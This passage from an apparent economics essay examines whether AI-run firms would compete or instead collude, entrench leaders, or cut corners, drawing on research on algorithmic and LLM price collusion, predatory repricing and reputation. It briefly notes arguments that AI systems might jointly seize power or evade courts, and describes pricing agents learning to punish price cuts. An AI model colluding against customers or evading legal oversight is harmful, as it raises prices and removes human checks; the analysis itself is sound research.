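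Liability can turn harm to strangers into a cost for the firm. Suppose a firm saves $1 per unit by dumping waste that causes $5 of damage. Dumping is profitable only if the chance of having to pay for the damage is below 20 per cent. Insurance matters more when firms are cheap to start, because a company with few assets can close when it loses in court, and its owners can open another. An insurer can pay the victims, and it has a reason to charge careless firms more. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) described lawsuits as a key way to get redress for AI harms in the near term in the United States, where federal AI legislation is moving slowly.

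Critics reply that this assumes AI systems will stay within the legal order. AISafety.info's *Can't we limit damage from AI systems* argues that customers can't switch to a competing product if the first one has dismantled the courts and the military. One AI system might gain enough of a lead to do this alone. Even if progress were smooth, many systems might become able to take power together, a possibility AISafety.info attributes to the researcher Paul Christiano.

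Hanson argued that the first possibility requires unusually "lumpy" progress, meaning a few breakthroughs so large that one team leaps past everyone else. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), he wrote that innovation is rarely like that. He also doubted that separate AIs would naturally merge into a single system. In the Quillette essay, he argued that people obey the law mainly because they fear punishment and disapproval, and that the same threats could restrain AIs. Any group that seized others' property would also have to fear being the next target.

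AI progress has been much faster than Robin Hanson expected in 2019, when he said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that human-level AI was at least a century away. But fast progress need not come in a few large jumps, and competition can still restrain AI systems if several suppliers advance quickly side by side. The speed of progress casts more doubt on his assumption that people can mostly deal with problems as they appear.

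His answer about AIs acting together depends on their having reasons to distrust one another. Copies of the same model working at rival firms might not have such reasons. The copying that makes market entry cheap and selection among firms fast could therefore also weaken the optimistic view, by making AI workers more alike across firms.

Some legal scholars think the law must change before AIs have reason to respect it. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that current law leaves people and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other though both would be better off at peace. They would give AIs rights to make contracts, hold property and sue, much as corporations can. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose companies that AIs run but people own, designed to respond to legal liability.

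### What must be true for the view to hold

For AI to strengthen competition against all three kinds of misbehaviour, several things must be true.

- The full sunk cost of entry, including data, equipment and reputation, must fall by a larger factor than incumbents' response lag.
- Challengers must be able to rent AI about as good as the incumbents' at a similar price. Hanson assumed many competing suppliers, but Shahidi and colleagues warn that the supply of agents could become as concentrated as the supply of the models behind them.
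- Customers' agents must serve the customers, have access to rival sellers and check firms' conduct as well as their prices.
- AI-run firms must differ enough for selection to favour the better ones, and newcomers must prefer undercutting high prices to matching them.
- Firms that harm outsiders must face a high enough chance of paying for it, and must have the assets or insurance to pay.
- AI-run firms must obey courts and regulators even when they could evade them.

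## The case that AI-run firms would collude instead of competing

The optimistic view depends on sellers wanting to undercut one another. AI-run firms might tacitly collude instead. People find this hard to sustain, but some of the obstacles may be smaller for AI.

### Why collusion tends to break down

Suppose five firms sell the same product. If they all charge the monopoly price, the price a single seller would choose, each earns 20 a month, for a total of 100. Any one of them could cut its price slightly, take every customer and earn nearly 100 that month. The high price therefore lasts only if a firm that cuts its price would lose more later than it gains now.

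The usual deterrent to undercutting is a price war, in which the other firms drop their prices to cost and nobody makes a profit. The threat works only if they notice a price cut quickly and recognise it as cheating, not as a response to weak demand. They also need to have settled on a price. Because discussing prices is illegal, firms that stay within the law must infer one another's intentions from what they charge. Harrington (2011), in *A Theory of Tacit Collusion*, modelled sellers who all know that rivals will match a price rise but don't know who should raise prices first or by how much. Prices in the model rise but stop short of the best price the sellers could have sustained.

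AI could make collusion easier in some ways. Capobianco and Gonzaga (2017) reproduce an assessment by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, of how algorithms affect the chance of collusion. According to the assessment, algorithms make collusion more likely by making prices more visible and letting firms react to one another more often. They make it less likely by affecting innovation and cost differences between firms, and their effect on barriers to entry could go either way. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, suggests that AI could also estimate the demand that rivals face, which would help sellers avoid starting a price war over an innocent price cut.

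### How many firms could hold the monopoly price

The incentive to cheat can be put into a formula, using the payoffs that Rao (2015), in *Repeated play and collusion in an N-firm Bertrand oligopoly*, sets out. Let n equal firms sell one product, and let π be the total profit per period at the monopoly price. The discount factor δ is the value today of one unit of profit that arrives next period. A firm that keeps to the monopoly price earns π/n in every period, which is worth

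π/n + δπ/n + δ²π/n + … = π/(n(1 − δ)).

A firm that undercuts earns almost π once and then nothing, because the others price at cost from then on. Keeping to the monopoly price is at least as good if π/(n(1 − δ)) ≥ π, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Two firms therefore need a discount factor δ of at least 0.5, and ten firms need at least 0.9. If r is the interest rate per period, then δ = 1/(1 + r), and at most 1 + 1/r firms can sustain the collusive price. At 10 per cent annual interest, that maximum depends heavily on how often prices can change.

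| Prices can change | Interest per period | Most firms that can hold the monopoly price |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 10% | 11 |
| Once a month | 0.83% | about 120 |
| Once a day | 0.027% | about 3,650 |

The five firms in the example are well within the limit. With monthly price changes, a firm that undercuts the others gains an extra 80 now but gives up 20 a month forever, a loss worth about 2,400 today.

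The period in this formula is the response lag. A short lag protects an incumbent from challengers, and it also discourages colluding firms from undercutting one another.

Very few markets have 3,650 sellers, and many markets with only ten have competitive prices, so impatience rarely prevents collusion. The formula shows that the monopoly price can last once every firm expects it to, but so can the competitive price. To collude, firms must come to expect the same high price, which people find hard to do without talking. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites older laboratory experiments in which people often colluded tacitly in pairs, rarely in threes and almost never in larger groups. In some later experiments, groups of three or four managed it.

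### Software that learned to punish price cuts

Calvano and colleagues tested whether software could reach such an understanding by itself. Their sellers were much simpler than today's LLM agents. Each used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a table estimating the value of each action in each situation. The situation was the pair of prices the two sellers had charged in the previous period. Each seller could choose from 15 prices, so its table held 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 estimates. After every period, it adjusted one estimate towards the profit it had just made plus the discounted value of its best next move. It chose prices at random at first and experimented less over time. The sellers could not communicate, were not instructed to collude, and started with no information about the market.

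The economists measured the result as a profit gain, which is 0 per cent if sellers earn competitive profits and 100 per cent if they earn monopoly profits. Across 1,000 runs with two sellers, the gain averaged 85 per cent. It fell to 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four.

High prices alone do not prove collusion, since a program that learns badly may overlook a profitable price cut. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one seller to cut its price for a single period and watched how the other responded. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other seller cut its price by about 13 per cent in the next period. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable more than 95 per cent of the time. Sellers with no memory of past prices could not punish a cut, and they earned little more than competitive profits.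 These results are good evidence that the sellers with memory had learned to deter undercutting.

This result is weaker evidence about real markets because the sellers took so long to learn. At one typical setting, they needed an average of 850,000 periods to settle down, which is more than 2,300 years of daily price changes, or about eight years if prices change every five minutes. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) summarises a 2022 critique by den Boer and colleagues, who argued that collusion this slow is irrelevant to any firm's planning and that it requires firms to coordinate on their choice of algorithm.

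Calvano and colleagues acknowledged that learning was slow, but pointed out that profits began to rise long before it was complete. Firms could also train their software in simulations before using it, though that training would only partly carry over. When the economists gave trained sellers new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85 to about 20 per cent, because each pair had developed its own way of coordinating. The gain then recovered to somewhat below its earlier level, in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

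The objection about learning time largely doesn't apply to LLM agents, which already know a good deal about pricing when they start. Cao and Hu cite an experiment in which GPT-4 sellers came close to the best collusive price within 100 periods. The objection about identical algorithms remains, though it is weaker if many firms rent the same few models.

### Committing to a pricing rule

A firm that leaves pricing to software commits itself for a while to the software's pricing rule, whereas a manager who sets prices by hand can change course at any moment. Lamba and Zhuk (2022), in *Pricing with algorithms*, argue that this commitment makes some collusion inevitable. In their model, each of two sellers chooses a rule that sets its price based on the other's current price. The rules react to each other almost instantly, but a seller can replace its rule only occasionally.

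In one of their examples, each seller earns 2 per customer if both charge the monopoly price and 1 if both charge the competitive price. If only one charges the competitive price, it earns 3 and the other earns nothing.

Suppose seller A always charges the competitive price. If seller B does the same, each earns 1. B earns the same if it adopts a rule of matching whatever A charges. When A can next change its rule, it won't gain customers by cutting its price or lose any by raising it, because B will match the new price at once. A therefore does best to charge the monopoly price, and each seller then earns 2. B foresees this, so it prefers matching to always charging the competitive price.

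Lamba and Zhuk show that when two sellers can choose between only two prices, the competitive price never lasts. Under two standard models of demand, the sellers always end up at the monopoly price. With more possible prices, neither seller earns less than it would under competition, and at least one eventually earns roughly the monopoly profit or more.

The claim that collusion is inevitable depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that each seller responds only to its rival's current rule. Patient sellers that also take past behaviour into account can sustain competitive prices, although Lamba and Zhuk consider the strategies this requires unrealistically complicated. The second assumption is that sellers keep their rules for much longer than the rules take to react. This fits a firm that leaves its pricing software alone for months but poorly describes one whose LLM agents rethink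 their whole strategy every hour, so more capable agents might weaken this kind of commitment.

### High prices without threats

In both of these accounts, a seller keeps its price high because its rival would respond to a cut. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that prices can stay high even without retaliation, so a regulator might not prevent collusion by banning software that retaliates.

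In their model, the first seller uses a "no-regret" algorithm, which learns from experience until no single fixed price would have earned it noticeably more over the whole period. The second seller ignores its rival and draws each price at random from a fixed set of probabilities. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* reports that the second seller earns the most by giving a high probability to very high prices and smaller probabilities to a wide range of lower ones.

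Suppose two sellers offer a product that costs nothing to make, buyers will pay up to 1, and the cheaper seller gets the sale. The first seller uses a learning algorithm to set its price. In 37 per cent of rounds the second seller charges 1, and in the rest it picks a price at random between 0.37 and 1. It can set the probabilities so that the first seller earns about 0.37 per round on average at any price in that range, winning every sale at 0.37 and only 37 per cent of sales just below 1. If the second seller then adjusts the probabilities slightly to make the top of the range the most profitable, the first seller's algorithm will learn to price there. The second seller wins the other 63 per cent of sales at an average price of about 0.58. Buyers pay about 0.74 on average, whereas competition would have pushed the price close to zero.

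Both sellers earn about 0.37, and the first can't do better, because the second won't react to anything it does. More generally, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices stay within a constant factor of the monopoly price if the second seller does at least as well as it would by pricing at random. The factor they prove is small, but their numerical evidence suggests that it is at least 0.74. For a slightly stricter type of no-regret algorithm, they show that the two sellers can reach an equilibrium in which neither would gain by switching to any other algorithm.

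The computer scientist Jason Hartline, interviewed by Quanta Magazine, objects that this is not collusion, because collusion requires two parties and one seller here is learning in good faith. If both sellers used the stricter type of algorithm, prices would become competitive, and Hartline would ban every other kind of pricing algorithm. Customers pay the high price whether or not it counts as collusion, though the distinction matters for deciding whom to blame.

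### Two sellers with the same AI adviser

Firms that use the same language model might coordinate without watching each other. Cao and Hu model two sellers who ask one model whether to charge a high or a low price and always follow its advice. In each round, the model has a hidden leaning, towards high prices with probability θ and otherwise towards low ones. Each seller receives separate advice, which matches this leaning with probability ρ, called output fidelity. Because both sellers' advice depends on the same leaning, a higher ρ makes them more likely to charge the same price.

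In the main example, each seller earns 3 if both charge the high price and 2 if both charge the low price. If only one charges the low price, that seller earns 3.5 and the other earns 1.5. The provider periodically retrains the model on the sellers' results. Retraining raises θ if sellers advised to charge the high price earned more on average than those advised to charge the low price, and lowers it if they earned less.

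The table shows this calculation for two levels of fidelity with θ at 0.5, which makes the model equally likely to lean either way.

| Output fidelity ρ | Average profit after high-price advice | Average profit after low-price advice | Effect of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2.37 | 2.63 | Model recommends high prices less often |
| 0.85 | 2.62 | 2.38 | Model recommends high prices more often |

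At the lower fidelity, a seller who charges the high price is too often undercut by the other. At the higher fidelity, it usually has company. The threshold between the two is

ρ = ½(1 + √((2 − r)/r)),

where r measures how profitable high prices are. It is 1.5 in this example, which puts the threshold at about 0.789. Below the threshold, the model always ends up recommending low prices. Above it, the outcome depends on where the model starts. With ρ at 0.85, a model that starts with θ above about 0.15 moves towards 0.85, and one that starts lower moves towards zero. With perfect fidelity, the model ends up always recommending high prices.

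Careful business practices can make collusion more likely. A firm that wants consistent pricing will reduce the randomness in its model's answers, which raises ρ. Infrequent retraining also makes collusion more likely if the model starts above the lower limit, because a large batch of data averages out lucky streaks of profit from low prices that might have pushed θ down. In simulations with ρ at 0.85 and θ starting at 0.5, 15 per cent of runs ended in collusion when the model was retrained every round, and all of them did when it was retrained every 64 rounds.

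A serious weakness of this example is that a seller always earns more by charging the low price, whatever the other does. Retraining doesn't reveal this because it compares rounds in which both sellers probably had high-price advice with rounds in which both probably had low-price advice. Once the model has settled at a θ of 0.85, a seller who follows its advice earns about 2.74 per round, while one who always charged the low price would earn about 3.11. The collusion therefore lasts only as long as neither firm checks whether it would earn more by ignoring the advice. Real LLM agents would also see their own sales history, which the theoretical model leaves out.

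Cao and Hu treat disobedience as a reduction in ρ. In their June 2026 revision, *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, they conclude that anything that loosens the link between the shared model and sellers' prices, including sellers using different AI providers, makes the market more competitive. But firms may not want a looser link. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* finds that more closely correlated algorithms leave consumers worse off, and that as customers become more sensitive to price, firms have more reason to accept less accurate predictions in exchange for coordination. AI agents that help customers find lower prices could therefore give sellers a stronger motive to use the same model.

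### Learning the same mistake

Programs can also earn collusive profits because they share a flaw. Dou, Goldstein and Ji, in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a financial market with several AI traders who had private information about an asset's value. A trader who places large orders on such information moves the price and leaves less profit for everyone, so the traders earn the most as a group if they all trade cautiously. The AI traders learned to trade cautiously without communicating.

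In some conditions, the traders colluded by punishing aggressive trading, much as Calvano's sellers punished price cuts. In others, the cause was a bias in how they learned. A trader that loses money on a large order through bad luck may stop placing large orders and never find out that the loss was bad luck. If it overrates a strategy because of good luck, it keeps using the strategy and discovers the error. The first kind of mistake therefore lasts longer, which makes traders more cautious. Since all the traders learned in the same way, they all became too cautious and shared the higher profits.

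Better AI would probably weaken some of these routes to collusion more than others. Where collusion rests on a shared mistake, a single firm with a better learning algorithm could trade aggressively or cut its price and keep the gain. The same is true where sellers follow a shared adviser against their own interests. Collusion that rests on punishment is more stable, because a smarter seller would see that it would lose more from undercutting than it gained.

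### Customers with nowhere better to go

If AI-run firms colluded in any of these ways, a firm that overcharged would lose few sales, so it would have no reason to stop. Easier comparison would not help buyers, because they would find little difference between sellers.

Newcomers would still have a reason to enter the market, but not necessarily to charge less. In the earlier example, where sellers charge 12 for something that costs 10, a newcomer that undercuts them earns 1,000 a day until they respond, and nothing after that. A newcomer that matches their price sells only 100 units a day but earns 200 a day for as long as the high price lasts. If the incumbents take 30 days to respond, undercutting earns 30,000, and matching takes 150 days to earn as much. If they respond within a day, undercutting earns only 1,000, which matching earns in five days. With a response that fast and a sunk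 cost of 20,000, undercutting would lose money, while matching would recover the cost in 100 days.

High prices could therefore attract many firms without falling. If customers buy 1,000 units a day in total, the sellers earn 730,000 a year. At 10 per cent interest, a firm that spent 20,000 to enter needs to earn 2,000 a year, so the market has room for 365 firms. The market would look highly competitive, but customers would still pay 12, and much of the extra money would go on setting up firms that nobody needed.

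So many sellers might not be able to coordinate. In the experiments by Calvano and colleagues, adding sellers reduced collusion, and an outsider that entered and left at random brought the profit gain below 60 per cent. But that outsider had to learn by trial and error how the others behaved, which a newcomer running on the same language model as the incumbents might not need to do.

Collusion would also weaken the market's selection against inefficient firms. When Calvano and colleagues gave one seller higher costs than the other, the two still colluded, and the less efficient seller got a disproportionate share of the extra profit. Under competition, that seller would have lost customers, so collusion would protect complacent management as well as high prices.

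## The case that leading firms would become impossible to displace

Collusion takes several sellers, but a leading firm can overcharge by itself if no challenger can afford to take its customers. AI might help a leader respond before a newcomer recovers its costs, learn from customers that newcomers don't have, buy young rivals, or get better terms from AI suppliers and from the companies that bring in buyers.

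### Responding within the hour

In the earlier example, copying an AI team cut the sunk cost of entry to 1,000, and the incumbent's highest safe margin fell to 0.07. That assumed the incumbent took 30 days to respond. If its software matches any price within an hour, T is 1/24 of a day, and

m* = 1,000/(500 × 1/24) = 48.

The product costs 10 to supply, so the incumbent could charge 58 before a newcomer gained anything by undercutting it. The monopoly price is probably lower than that. If so, the threat of entry no longer limits the price. At a price of 12, a challenger would earn about 42 in its first hour and never recover the other 958 of its sunk cost. Winning customers four times as fast would only reduce the safe margin to 12. The sunk cost would have to fall to about 28 to bring the safe margin back to 1.33.

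Some sellers already respond this fast. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) tracked prices at the five largest online retailers of allergy medicines. Two could change their prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them early on Sunday mornings. Amazon has estimated that it can detect a price change almost anywhere on the internet within hours for thousands of popular products, according to a US government lawsuit cited in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025).

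An incumbent can also promise to match any lower price. Stiglitz pointed out that firms write such promises into sales contracts. The promise removes a challenger's reason to undercut the incumbent, though customers may welcome it.

*Hunting Unicorns* (Edlin, Roux and colleagues, 2019) used a laboratory game to test the effect of letting an incumbent cut prices freely. Each unit cost the incumbent 20 to supply and its potential rival 30, and both paid a fixed cost in each period they traded. The incumbent's most profitable price without a rival was 50, while the rival needed a price of about 37 to make entry worthwhile. In theory the rival should stay out, because the incumbent can respond to entry with a price below 30 and still make a profit.

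Incumbents usually charged the monopoly price before a rival entered, as the theory predicts. But a significant number of rivals entered anyway, and incumbents then typically cut prices below the rival's break-even level. Customers in the game therefore got some of their low prices because rivals entered when they should have stayed out. AI agents that predicted the incumbent's response more accurately might make this mistake less often, which would leave customers worse off.

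Edlin's *Stopping Above-Cost Predatory Pricing* (2001) describes how American Airlines responded when Vanguard Airlines began flying between Kansas City and Dallas at low fares. American matched the fares, cut its prices by over 25 per cent and added flights. After Vanguard gave up, American raised its fares and reduced its flights. The US government sued and lost because the trial court found that American's prices had stayed above its variable costs.

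### Pressure on slower rivals

A leader with faster software might prefer a rival that keeps its prices high to no rival at all. In Brown and MacKay's 2025 model, the faster firm commits to a pricing rule that responds to its rival's price before the rival can change it again. In their most extreme example, the fast firm reacts instantly and never changes its rule. Two ordinary competitors would each charge 1.00. The fast firm instead charges 1.93 as long as its rival charges 2.15, and switches to its own most profitable response if the rival charges anything else. The rival's best alternative is to charge 1.14, but that would earn it no more, so it charges 2.15.

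Customers then pay about twice the competitive price. The fast firm's profit rises by 61 per cent, while its rival's barely changes, from 0.75 to 0.76. A newcomer in the rival's position survives but earns little to grow with. The slower firm can end up charging a high price without understanding what is happening. In a simulation with a simpler pricing rule and a smaller speed advantage, a rival that simply moved its price in whichever direction had recently raised its profit settled at a high price after about 20 rounds.

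The effect in real markets is probably much smaller. The retailer that repriced daily charged 10 per cent more for the same allergy medicines than the fastest retailer, and those that repriced weekly charged about 30 per cent more. Slow retailers may be more expensive for other reasons too. Brown and MacKay fitted a model to these data and estimated that differences in pricing technology raised average prices by 5 per cent.

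A challenger that can rent software as fast as the leader's escapes this kind of pressure. But it still has no more time to recover its entry costs, because the leader responds within the hour.

### What would weaken the advantage of speed

The ability to cut prices quickly protects a leader only from challengers that are no better than it is. Suppose the leader's cost is 10 per unit and a challenger's is 9. If the leader cuts its price to 10, the challenger can sell just below that and earn almost 1 per unit. At 500 units a day, it recovers a sunk cost of 1,000 in little more than two days. Offering a different product also helps a challenger because, as Stiglitz noted, it makes competition after entry less fierce. Southwest entered most of the routes it threatened, even though its rivals could change their fares almost at once.

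A leader may also choose not to change its prices as fast as it can. In the model in *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026), software that undercuts a rival very quickly makes the rival cut its own price faster, so both lose profits they could have earned while prices were falling. In some markets, such as those with loyal customers or limited capacity, a firm may therefore do better with slower software. It could still program the software to react faster to newcomers than to familiar rivals.

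A more dependable remedy is to have customers sign binding contracts with a newcomer before the leader can respond. Because entry is cheap, these contracts can be short. With a sunk cost of 1,000, a one-week commitment from customers reduces the safe margin from 48 to about 0.29.

Persuading customers to sign may be harder. Each would rather let others commit, wait for the leader to cut its price, and then buy from the leader. Edlin saw this problem in the Vanguard case. Passengers might all have kept their low fares if most had continued to fly with Vanguard, but no single passenger's choice affected whether it survived. Buying agents could help by committing thousands of customers at once, on condition that enough others join.

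Leaders can use contracts too. Stiglitz described a market in which a new group of customers arrives each year and one new firm signs them all up for life at the highest price they will accept. Customers have no reason to wait, because every other firm charges the same and signing again would cost money. Later firms can't win customers who have already signed. The market contains many firms, yet every customer pays the monopoly price. Whether contracts help challengers therefore depends on who reaches the customers first and how long the contracts last.

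A regulator could lengthen the response lag directly. Edlin proposed requiring a dominant firm to keep its price unchanged for 12 to 18 months after a newcomer undercuts it by 20 per cent. In the example, a challenger with costs of 10 could then enter profitably whenever the incumbent charged much more than 12.50, since 20 per cent off 12.50 is 10. The incumbent's highest safe price would fall from 58 to about 12.50.

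In the laboratory game, a related rule that banned the incumbent from cutting prices by more than 20 per cent after a rival entered made customers 17 per cent better off. But total welfare fell, because the rule attracted higher-cost rivals, whose entry duplicated fixed costs. Another rule, which made the incumbent's price cuts permanent, raised customers' gains by 11 per cent and left total welfare roughly unchanged. Outside the laboratory, a European court ruled against some above-cost price cuts by monopolists in 1996, and the US Department of Transportation proposed a similar restriction on major airlines in 1998 (Elhauge 2003).

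### Learning from customers

A firm with more customers collects more data, which it can use to improve its product and attract still more customers. Stiglitz observed that firms that learn by producing may gain by selling below cost at first. Customers benefit while prices are low, but the winner may end up so far ahead that no rival can afford to catch up.

The size of the lead depends on how much the extra data improves the product. The error in a statistical estimate typically shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so a leader with a million customers has a tenth of the error of a challenger with ten thousand. Few customers will notice if the leader's forecasts are wrong by 0.1 per cent and the challenger's by 1 per cent, but they will notice if the figures are 1 and 10 per cent. Extra data also matters more where rare events are important, as in self-driving cars,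 because even a large firm may have seen only a few examples.

Capable general-purpose models reduce the advantage that leading firms get from experience with customers, because a newcomer's agents start with broad knowledge that firms once needed that experience to gain. Challengers can also use AI to study a leader's product and copy its methods, even if they can't get the data behind it.

Copying has a drawback for the challenger, though, because the next newcomer can copy the challenger. Stiglitz showed that more potential entrants can discourage entry, because each expects another to take its profits soon after it enters. He also described a case in which each newcomer commits to equipment with slightly lower running costs and drives out the previous leader. The leader keeps changing, but customers still pay close to the monopoly price.

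Some customer data is useful only for serving the customer it came from. An AI bookkeeper that has handled a shop's accounts for five years has built up information about the shop's suppliers and habits that a replacement would have to gather again. Data portability, which lets customers take their records to another firm, would reduce this kind of lock-in. It would do much less to reduce the advantage a leading firm gains from the combined data of millions of customers, because each customer can take only their own records.

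### Buying the challenger

A leader can also remove a challenger by buying it. Suppose the leader would earn 100 a month alone, but each firm would earn 30 if they competed. Buying the challenger would then raise the leader's earnings by 70 a month, while its owners would give up only 30. Any price between those amounts makes both sides better off, but customers lose the benefit of competition.

Amazon's purchase of Quidsi, which ran the online shop Diapers.com, is a much-disputed example. According to BloombergQuint's *Amazon Emails Show Effort to Weaken Diapers.com Before Buying It*, an Amazon executive called Quidsi Amazon's main short-term competitor and wanted to match its prices "no matter what the cost". A member of Congress said documents showed that Amazon was willing to lose $200 million on diapers in a single month. GeekWire reported that Amazon bought Quidsi for $545 million during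 the price war and closed it less than seven years later. The same member of Congress accused Amazon of raising diaper prices after the purchase. Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, said he did not remember such a plan and that Amazon had matched competitors' prices.

ITIF's *The Flawed Analysis Underlying Calls for Antitrust Reform* (2023) disputes that this harmed competition, arguing that online retail is easy to enter and that parents can also buy diapers in ordinary shops. If so, Amazon could not have overcharged for long. The case still illustrates how a price war can help a firm buy a challenger for less, because a challenger that is losing money is less able to hold out for a high price.

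Buying rivals is harder to sustain when entry is cheap. A leader that pays far more than 1,000 for each challenger gives other people a reason to start one. The founders of an AI-run firm might sell it, copy its team of agents and start again, unless the terms of sale forbid this. Buying rivals therefore protects a leader better where something else, such as data or a licence, limits their number.

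### Suppliers and platforms

Few companies can afford to train the most capable AI models or own the computing power to run them at scale, so most AI-run firms would have to rent both. A supplier might give a large incumbent a discount, or enter the incumbent's market and keep its best model for itself. If a challenger pays $1 more for AI per unit of output, the incumbent can charge $1 more per unit without attracting new competitors.

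An incumbent could also hold capacity it doesn't need. In another of Stiglitz's models, the incumbent builds each new plant before the old one wears out, so a rival never has a good time to enter the market. Customers still pay the monopoly price, and the incumbent wastes some of its profit on idle equipment. Reserving scarce computing power years ahead could have a similar effect.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, would limit what AI suppliers could charge. Challengers could use these models even if the leading AI companies refused to sell to them. But the models would need to be good enough for the task, and challengers would still need to rent computing power.

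Platforms can also limit how many customers a challenger reaches, which is a different part of the calculation. Suppose most people buy through AI agents that a few platforms provide, and the platforms admit only approved sellers. If a challenger can't reach four-fifths of its potential customers, q falls from 500 to 100 and the incumbent's safe margin is five times as high. Open standards that let any buyer's agent deal with any seller's would remove this barrier, but they would also make it easier for fraudulent sellers to reach buyers. Platforms therefore have a legitimate reason to screen sellers as well as a self-interested one.

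A platform can also decide how often sellers may change their prices. In Brown and MacKay's 2025 model, a platform that values customers' gains at least as much as sellers' profits gives no seller a speed advantage. A platform that competes with its sellers and gives customers' gains half as much weight as its own profits chooses the greatest possible speed advantage for itself. Requiring every seller on a platform to reprice at the same intervals would remove that advantage. Long intervals would also give newcomers more time to recover their costs.

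### Has AI favoured large firms so far?

*AI and the Economy* (2026) notes that AI can make it easier for new firms to enter a market but can also strengthen economies of scale and the advantages of moving first. Theory alone therefore doesn't settle which effect is larger, and the evidence so far is mostly about who uses AI.

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) matched accounts for ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's workplace product, with the finances of US public companies. Adopters were larger and more valuable than non-adopters, and they spent more on research, sales and administration. The comparison counts companies that use only other suppliers' AI as non-adopters and leaves out private start-ups, the most likely challengers.

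*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found a similar pattern among the largest companies. Outside the technology sector, firms with deep AI integration had about 20 per cent more employees than those with minimal adoption. Large firms can spread the fixed costs of adopting AI over more revenue. But the study also found signs that highly valued firms are more likely to adopt AI, so a link between AI and success doesn't prove that AI caused the success. Chatterji and colleagues cite older research, including a 2024 study by Babina and co-authors, that links AI investment to firm growth and product innovation.

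Leading firms have also attracted a growing share of the workers with AI skills who change companies, according to *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026). This could make these firms harder to catch up with while AI still depends on scarce human experts. The advantage would matter less if agents took over most of the experts' work and challengers could rent those agents.

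These studies suggest that large firms have had a head start, but none measures whether leaders' market shares rose because of AI or whether challengers displaced them less often. Large firms may simply adopt new technology first, with smaller ones catching up as it becomes cheaper. If the barrier were lasting, leaders would still have lower costs or better quality after challengers had access to the same models.

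## The case that competition would reward misconduct

Competition could also fail to check misconduct even without collusion or an unbeatable leader. If firms can cut costs by cheating customers or polluting, fierce competition may keep prices low and still make conduct worse, because honest firms must do the same or lose business.

### When misconduct lowers costs

*Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (Shleifer, 2004) argues that competition spreads conduct that people often blame on greed. For example, a firm that cuts its costs by hiring children can lower its prices, and its rivals must then hire children too or risk going out of business.

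Shleifer assumed that owners value ethical conduct but will pay less for it as their income falls. Suppose an owner sells 1,000 units a year at 12, and each unit costs 10 to make with adult workers or 9 with children. Refusing to hire children costs the owner 1,000 a year and leaves an income of 2,000 instead of 3,000. If rivals hire children and the price falls to 11, refusing still costs 1,000 but leaves an income of only 1,000, and at a price of 10 it leaves no income at all.

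Competition favours only some kinds of misconduct. A firm that bribes a customs official to reduce a tariff saves money, and neither side has any reason to report the other. Rivals then have to bribe too, or charge more. But if an official demands a bribe for a permit the firm was already entitled to, the firm's costs rise and it has a reason to complain. Misconduct can also spread because it attracts customers, as lenient testing did for New York's emissions-testing stations.

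An AI manager has no personal income to protect, so its developer might be able to train it to resist the temptation to cheat that Shleifer described, however low profits fell. But competition could still select against the firm, because it would have higher costs than dishonest rivals. Its owners could replace the AI with a less scrupulous one, and if they didn't, the firm might close.

Shleifer doubted that customers would solve the problem, because most want cheap shoes and don't care who makes them. Campaigns work better against companies such as Nike, whose brand earns enough to pay for better conduct. Dewatripont and Tirole (2022), in *The Morality of Markets*, dispute the general claim that competition erodes morality. In their model, intense competition does not change the behaviour of profitable suppliers who care about the consequences of their actions, though it may lower the standards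 of non-profits and highly ethical suppliers. Whether competition erodes morality therefore depends largely on whether honest firms have any profit left to give up.

Fines can remove the cost advantage of misconduct, as can liability for pollution. Shleifer expected governments with weak enforcement to struggle, but he was hopeful about the long run because competition makes societies richer, and richer societies will pay more for ethical conduct. In an economy of AI-run firms, that hope would depend on whether most people shared in the growth.

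### The price of a good reputation

The classic reply is that a firm with a good reputation has too much to lose by cheating. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, showed when this is true. They assumed that no court enforces promises about quality and that customers can't judge quality before they buy. In their model, once a firm cheats anyone, every customer knows by the next period and stops buying from it. Even then, a firm that sells at cost will cheat, because it loses no future profit when its customers leave.

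The condition for honesty is simple if every unit costs the same to make. Let cH be the cost of good quality, cL the cost of poor quality and p the price of the good product. Let r be the interest over the time customers take to find out. An honest firm earns p − cH per unit in every period, which is worth (p − cH)/r today. A cheat earns p − cL once, which is worth (p − cL)/(1 + r). Honesty pays at least as well if

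p − cH ≥ r(cH − cL).

The price must therefore cover the cost of good quality plus a premium of r(cH − cL), the interest rate times the difference in cost between good and poor quality. If good quality costs 8, poor quality costs 5, and customers take a year to detect poor quality, the premium at 10 per cent interest is 0.30. At a price of 8.20, an honest firm's future profits are worth 2.00 for each unit it sells per year, while cheating is worth about 2.91. At 8.30, honesty and cheating are worth the same.

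The premium grows with the time customers take to discover the poor quality.

| Time to discovery | Premium needed | Lowest price at which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.01 | 8.01 |
| One month | 0.02 | 8.02 |
| One year | 0.30 | 8.30 |
| Five years | 1.83 | 9.83 |

Customers' AI agents could make honesty much easier for firms to sustain by testing products and sharing the results. They would help less with a roof or a pension, whose faults may not appear for years.

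### Why low prices can undermine honesty

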